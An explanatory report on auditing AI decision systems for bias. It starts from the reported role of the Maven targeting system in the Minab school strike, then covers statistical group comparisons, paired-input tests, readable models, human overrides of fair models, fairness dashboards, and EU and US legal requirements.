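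In July, CNN reported that the database had contained warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources said that senior commanders had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If many Iranian targets had the same warning, it would not have made the school stand out, but the published accounts don't include how common the warnings were.

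Accounts of AI's role differ. Officials at first considered it unlikely that an AI system had caused the error, according to the legal website Just Security. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several contributing causes, including flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary of that report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

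Palantir disputes that its software was to blame and says there is no evidence for it, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Both accounts could be partly right, because software can process an outdated record exactly as designed and people can rely too much on the result. Another article in Lawfare argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

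The Pentagon's findings would help to settle this, but Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that it had still not released them by 26 November. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) had reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

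Nothing reported so far establishes that demographic bias contributed to the strike. One outdated record does not show a systematic difference between groups, although such a difference could arise if a military updated its records less often for some populations than for others.

The published accounts of the Minab strike don't describe what explanation, if any, Maven gave, so it isn't an established case of a failed explanation. A faithful explanation might have included the database's listing of the site as a naval facility and the site's location next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Those details would have made the target look more convincing. The age of the record would have been more useful to a reviewer, but commanders reportedly had warnings about that and approved the strike anyway.

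## Which checks find bias that explanations miss, and what does the law require?

A lender can look for bias without explaining individual decisions, by comparing outcomes between groups or running paired-input tests. It can also compare what its staff finally decide with what the model advised. Each check needs different data and can miss different kinds of bias.

### Comparing outcomes and errors by group

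To compare approval rates, a lender needs a record of each applicant's group and the model's recommendation. To compare error rates, it also needs to know who later repaid. Neither comparison requires examining the model, so both work as well on a neural network as on a short list of rules. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, suggest that developers of medical tools combine explanations with group measures like these.

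The main practical obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap, using a standard test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the groups are the same size, the number of people it needs in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates and d is their difference. For approval rates of 45% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group. The table shows how this number changes in harder cases with the same five-point gap.

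| Comparison | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, groups of equal size | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| Approval rates, one group is 10% of applicants | 840 | 8,400 |
| Approval rates, one group is 1% of applicants | 760 | 76,000 |
| False negative rates of a parole tool, groups of equal size, 40% of each rearrested | 3,830 | 7,650 |

The last row requires more people than the first because only people who were later rearrested count towards a false negative rate. Detecting a gap half as wide would require about four times as many people in every row.

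Checking one trait at a time can also miss gaps between combinations of traits. If a model approves 50% of Black men and white women but only 30% of Black women and white men, and all four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 40% for each race and each sex. Comparing combinations of traits would find the gap, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations. Testing each at the usual 5% significance level would produce about four false alarms if there were no real gaps.

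Many lenders have no record of applicants' race. They can guess it from names and addresses, but wrong guesses make a gap between groups look smaller. If a lender misclassifies a random 20% of each of two equal-sized groups, a true gap of five points looks like three, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many applicants.

More cases do not help when the labels are unfair, as arrest records may be, or when outcomes are missing. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

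### Paired-input tests in practice

A paired-input test doesn't require outcomes or records of anyone's group, because the tester writes both versions of each case. It also needs fewer cases, because the two versions differ only in the trait being tested. If changing the trait alters 6% of decisions in one direction and 1% in the other, the gap is five percentage points, and about 220 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it.

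The difficult part is changing the trait everywhere it appears. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used the CVs, transcripts, essays and letters of recommendation, among other materials, from 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. The researchers had language models change pronouns, titles, words such as "son", and gendered jobs and clubs. They replaced each applicant's name with that of a past applicant from the same country, to keep the apparent nationality the same.

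To study unfair labels, they treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20 points, as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, and trained models on the altered scores. The models worked from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text of each application, and did not have gender as a separate input. If such a model learns the altered scores perfectly, the average gap between the male and female versions of an application is

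gap = gap with unaltered scores + 2b × change in the estimated chance that the applicant is a man

Swapping the gender signals changed that estimated chance by 0.91, so the embeddings contained almost complete information about gender. With unaltered scores, the model favoured women by 0.64 points. If b is 1, the formula predicts a gap of −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or 1.18 points in favour of men. The measured gaps broadly followed this pattern. When b reached 2.5, the top 20% of applicants, whom the model would admit, included almost no women.

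A model can pass this test and still be biased. Isley and colleagues also removed the gender signals before computing the embeddings, which made the two versions of each application identical and the gap zero. But given one man's redacted application and one woman's, a model could still identify which was which about 81% of the time. A model trained on redacted applications can therefore learn to favour men, and swapping names and pronouns cannot reveal that bias.

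A model can also fail the test for reasons other than prejudiced training labels. The model that preferred women was trained on scores that the researchers treated as fair. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly after controlling for detailed measures of applicants' qualifications. The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that correlate with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions forced the gap to zero, which unfairly penalized women.

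Paired-input tests also ignore outcomes, so they can't show whether a model is less accurate for one group.

### Do readable models avoid the problem?

Explanations of complicated models can be unreliable, and a theorem shows that some explanation methods are no better than guessing in the worst case. One response is to use a model that people can read directly. Isley and colleagues tried this with the same applications. They worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 measures of things such as coursework, work experience and the strength of recommendations. A language model scored every application on each measure, and a regression gave each measure a weight. A person can understand what each weight refers to, although there are many to read.

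These models showed almost no gap in the paired-input test. At every level of bias in the training scores, the classes they selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. The comparison favours these models somewhat, because staff of the same programme helped to choose the measures and gave the scores that counted as correct.

The models based on embeddings predicted the altered scores better than the readable models did, but predicted the original scores less well. A developer normally has only the biased records, so would conclude that the worse model was more accurate.

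But a readable model learns its weights from those records. In another test, the researchers altered the scores to favour applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The readable models again passed the paired-input test, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the advantage grew. Someone reading the weights would see that an economics degree counted heavily, which might seem reasonable for a public policy course. They wouldn't see from the weights that the rule mostly benefited men or gave the degree too much credit.

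Reading a rule doesn't reveal its cause either. An internal Amazon hiring program once penalized CVs containing terms such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Anyone could see this penalty in a readable model, but the right remedy depends on its cause. People usually blame biased hiring records, but Isley and colleagues point out that even fair records could produce such a penalty if the model lacked information about qualifications that correlate with gender.

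### When people override a fair model

Even a model that passes every test can lead to biased decisions if people override its advice more often for one group. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Recruiters turn down 4 of the recommended men and 10 of the recommended women, so they interview 36 men and 30 women. An audit of the model would show no gap, but the final decisions have a gap of six percentage points. The employer needs a record of both the advice and the decision for each candidate to find out where the gap arose.

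In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied how checking a model before deployment interacts with human review during use. Each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game in which they decided how much money to return to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

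About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "fair" model that did not. Both advised groups saw a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics and learned whether their model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. When a model's overall grades for two applicants differed by two steps, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who ignored the advice. Most would have earned more by always following either model.

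Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The generic model's advice favoured men and Germans, and people who used it favoured men. With the fair model, the gender preference disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as strongly with the fair model as without advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred, and recommend regular monitoring of the final decisions.

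The model was fair only in that it left out two inputs. It still used income and education, which may be proxies for gender or nationality, so some of the remaining bias could have come from the model. Only a few euros were at stake, and professionals filling a real vacancy might give the advice more attention.

Monitoring final decisions can miss bias or suggest it where there is none. A recruiter who corrects a model's mistakes will override it more often for the group it gets wrong more often, so unequal override rates are not always unfair. Combining everyone's decisions can hide bias. In the experiment, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, so the preferences might partly cancel out if a company pooled the two countries' results. Monitoring each recruiter separately avoids this but leaves too few cases. A recruiter who assesses 150 men and 150 women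 a year would need about ten years to reach 1,530 of each.

### Can people without technical training use these checks?

Data scientists usually choose and interpret fairness measures. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers could do so with FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a program that suggests job vacancies treats different groups. The dashboard has two comparisons of group rates, a measure of whether similar candidates get the same suggestions, and a paired-input measure called "what-if fairness", and it combines all four into an overall score for each group. The candidates were invented, and the researchers had built in biases by age, gender and language fluency.

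Participants chose a trait and named the group that the program treated worst. Forty-two of the 70 were right, 14 gave an unclear answer such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Yet the median score on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Time spent on the task predicted who found the right group, but test scores and people's confidence in their understanding did not.

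The dashboard calculates a score for every group, so the user only has to find the lowest. Finding out why a group scores low is harder. When the researchers asked which other traits might have contributed to the bias, only ten people used the page designed to answer that question.

The measures are also easy to confuse. Verheyden and colleagues define the "impact ratio" as a group's rate divided by the most privileged group's rate, so a low ratio is the warning sign. But they later describe a high ratio as a sign of unfairness.

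The dashboard hides results for groups too small to give reliable figures. This prevents false alarms and protects privacy, but a small group could be the worst treated and never appear. Verheyden and colleagues recommend testing users' understanding before they make more consequential decisions, and treating the result of a single session as preliminary.

### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions mostly require human oversight or individual reasons. The table shows the position in December 2026.

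| Rule | Individual reason? | Test for bias? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | No | No | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 10: data used to build a system | No | Yes | Same dates as Article 14 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: right to explanation | Yes | No | Since 2 August 2026, but its present reach is unclear |
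| EU data protection law, after the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling | Yes | No | Now |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: reasons for refusing credit | Yes | No | Now |

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. These duties were to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

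The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret and override its output. The professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues had similar help, but the generic model still shifted their choices towards men.

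Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take measures to detect, prevent and correct them. This examination covers the data used to train and test a system, so it would not by itself reveal bias in people's decisions to override the system.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to get missing group data. Companies may now process sensitive information such as ethnicity or health, for any AI system, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must delete the information afterwards. However, the regulation does not create "any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction" beyond the existing duties on developers of high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that this leaves the decision to the companies.

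Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without such information. An explanation of one decision can expose an error that a group comparison would miss, such as counting someone else's debt against the person, but it does not reveal a difference between groups.

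The amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, does not postpone this right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

EU data protection law already gives people a similar right when a decision is automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough, but a mathematical formula would not. If a company claims that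 an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. The right may not help when a person makes the final decision and does not rely heavily on the automated score.

American lenders have to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it is not enough to cite internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, told lenders using AI not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons if those reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused someone. In May 2025, the agency withdrew a related 2022 circular on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty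 remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations.

In April 2026, the same regulator announced that it would stop using disparate impact, the statistical analysis of whether a lending practice disadvantages a group even without intent, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. None of the three major changes listed in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* removes the duty to give reasons. An American lender must therefore still tell each applicant it refuses why, but the CFPB will no longer use the Act to check whether refusals fall more heavily on one group.
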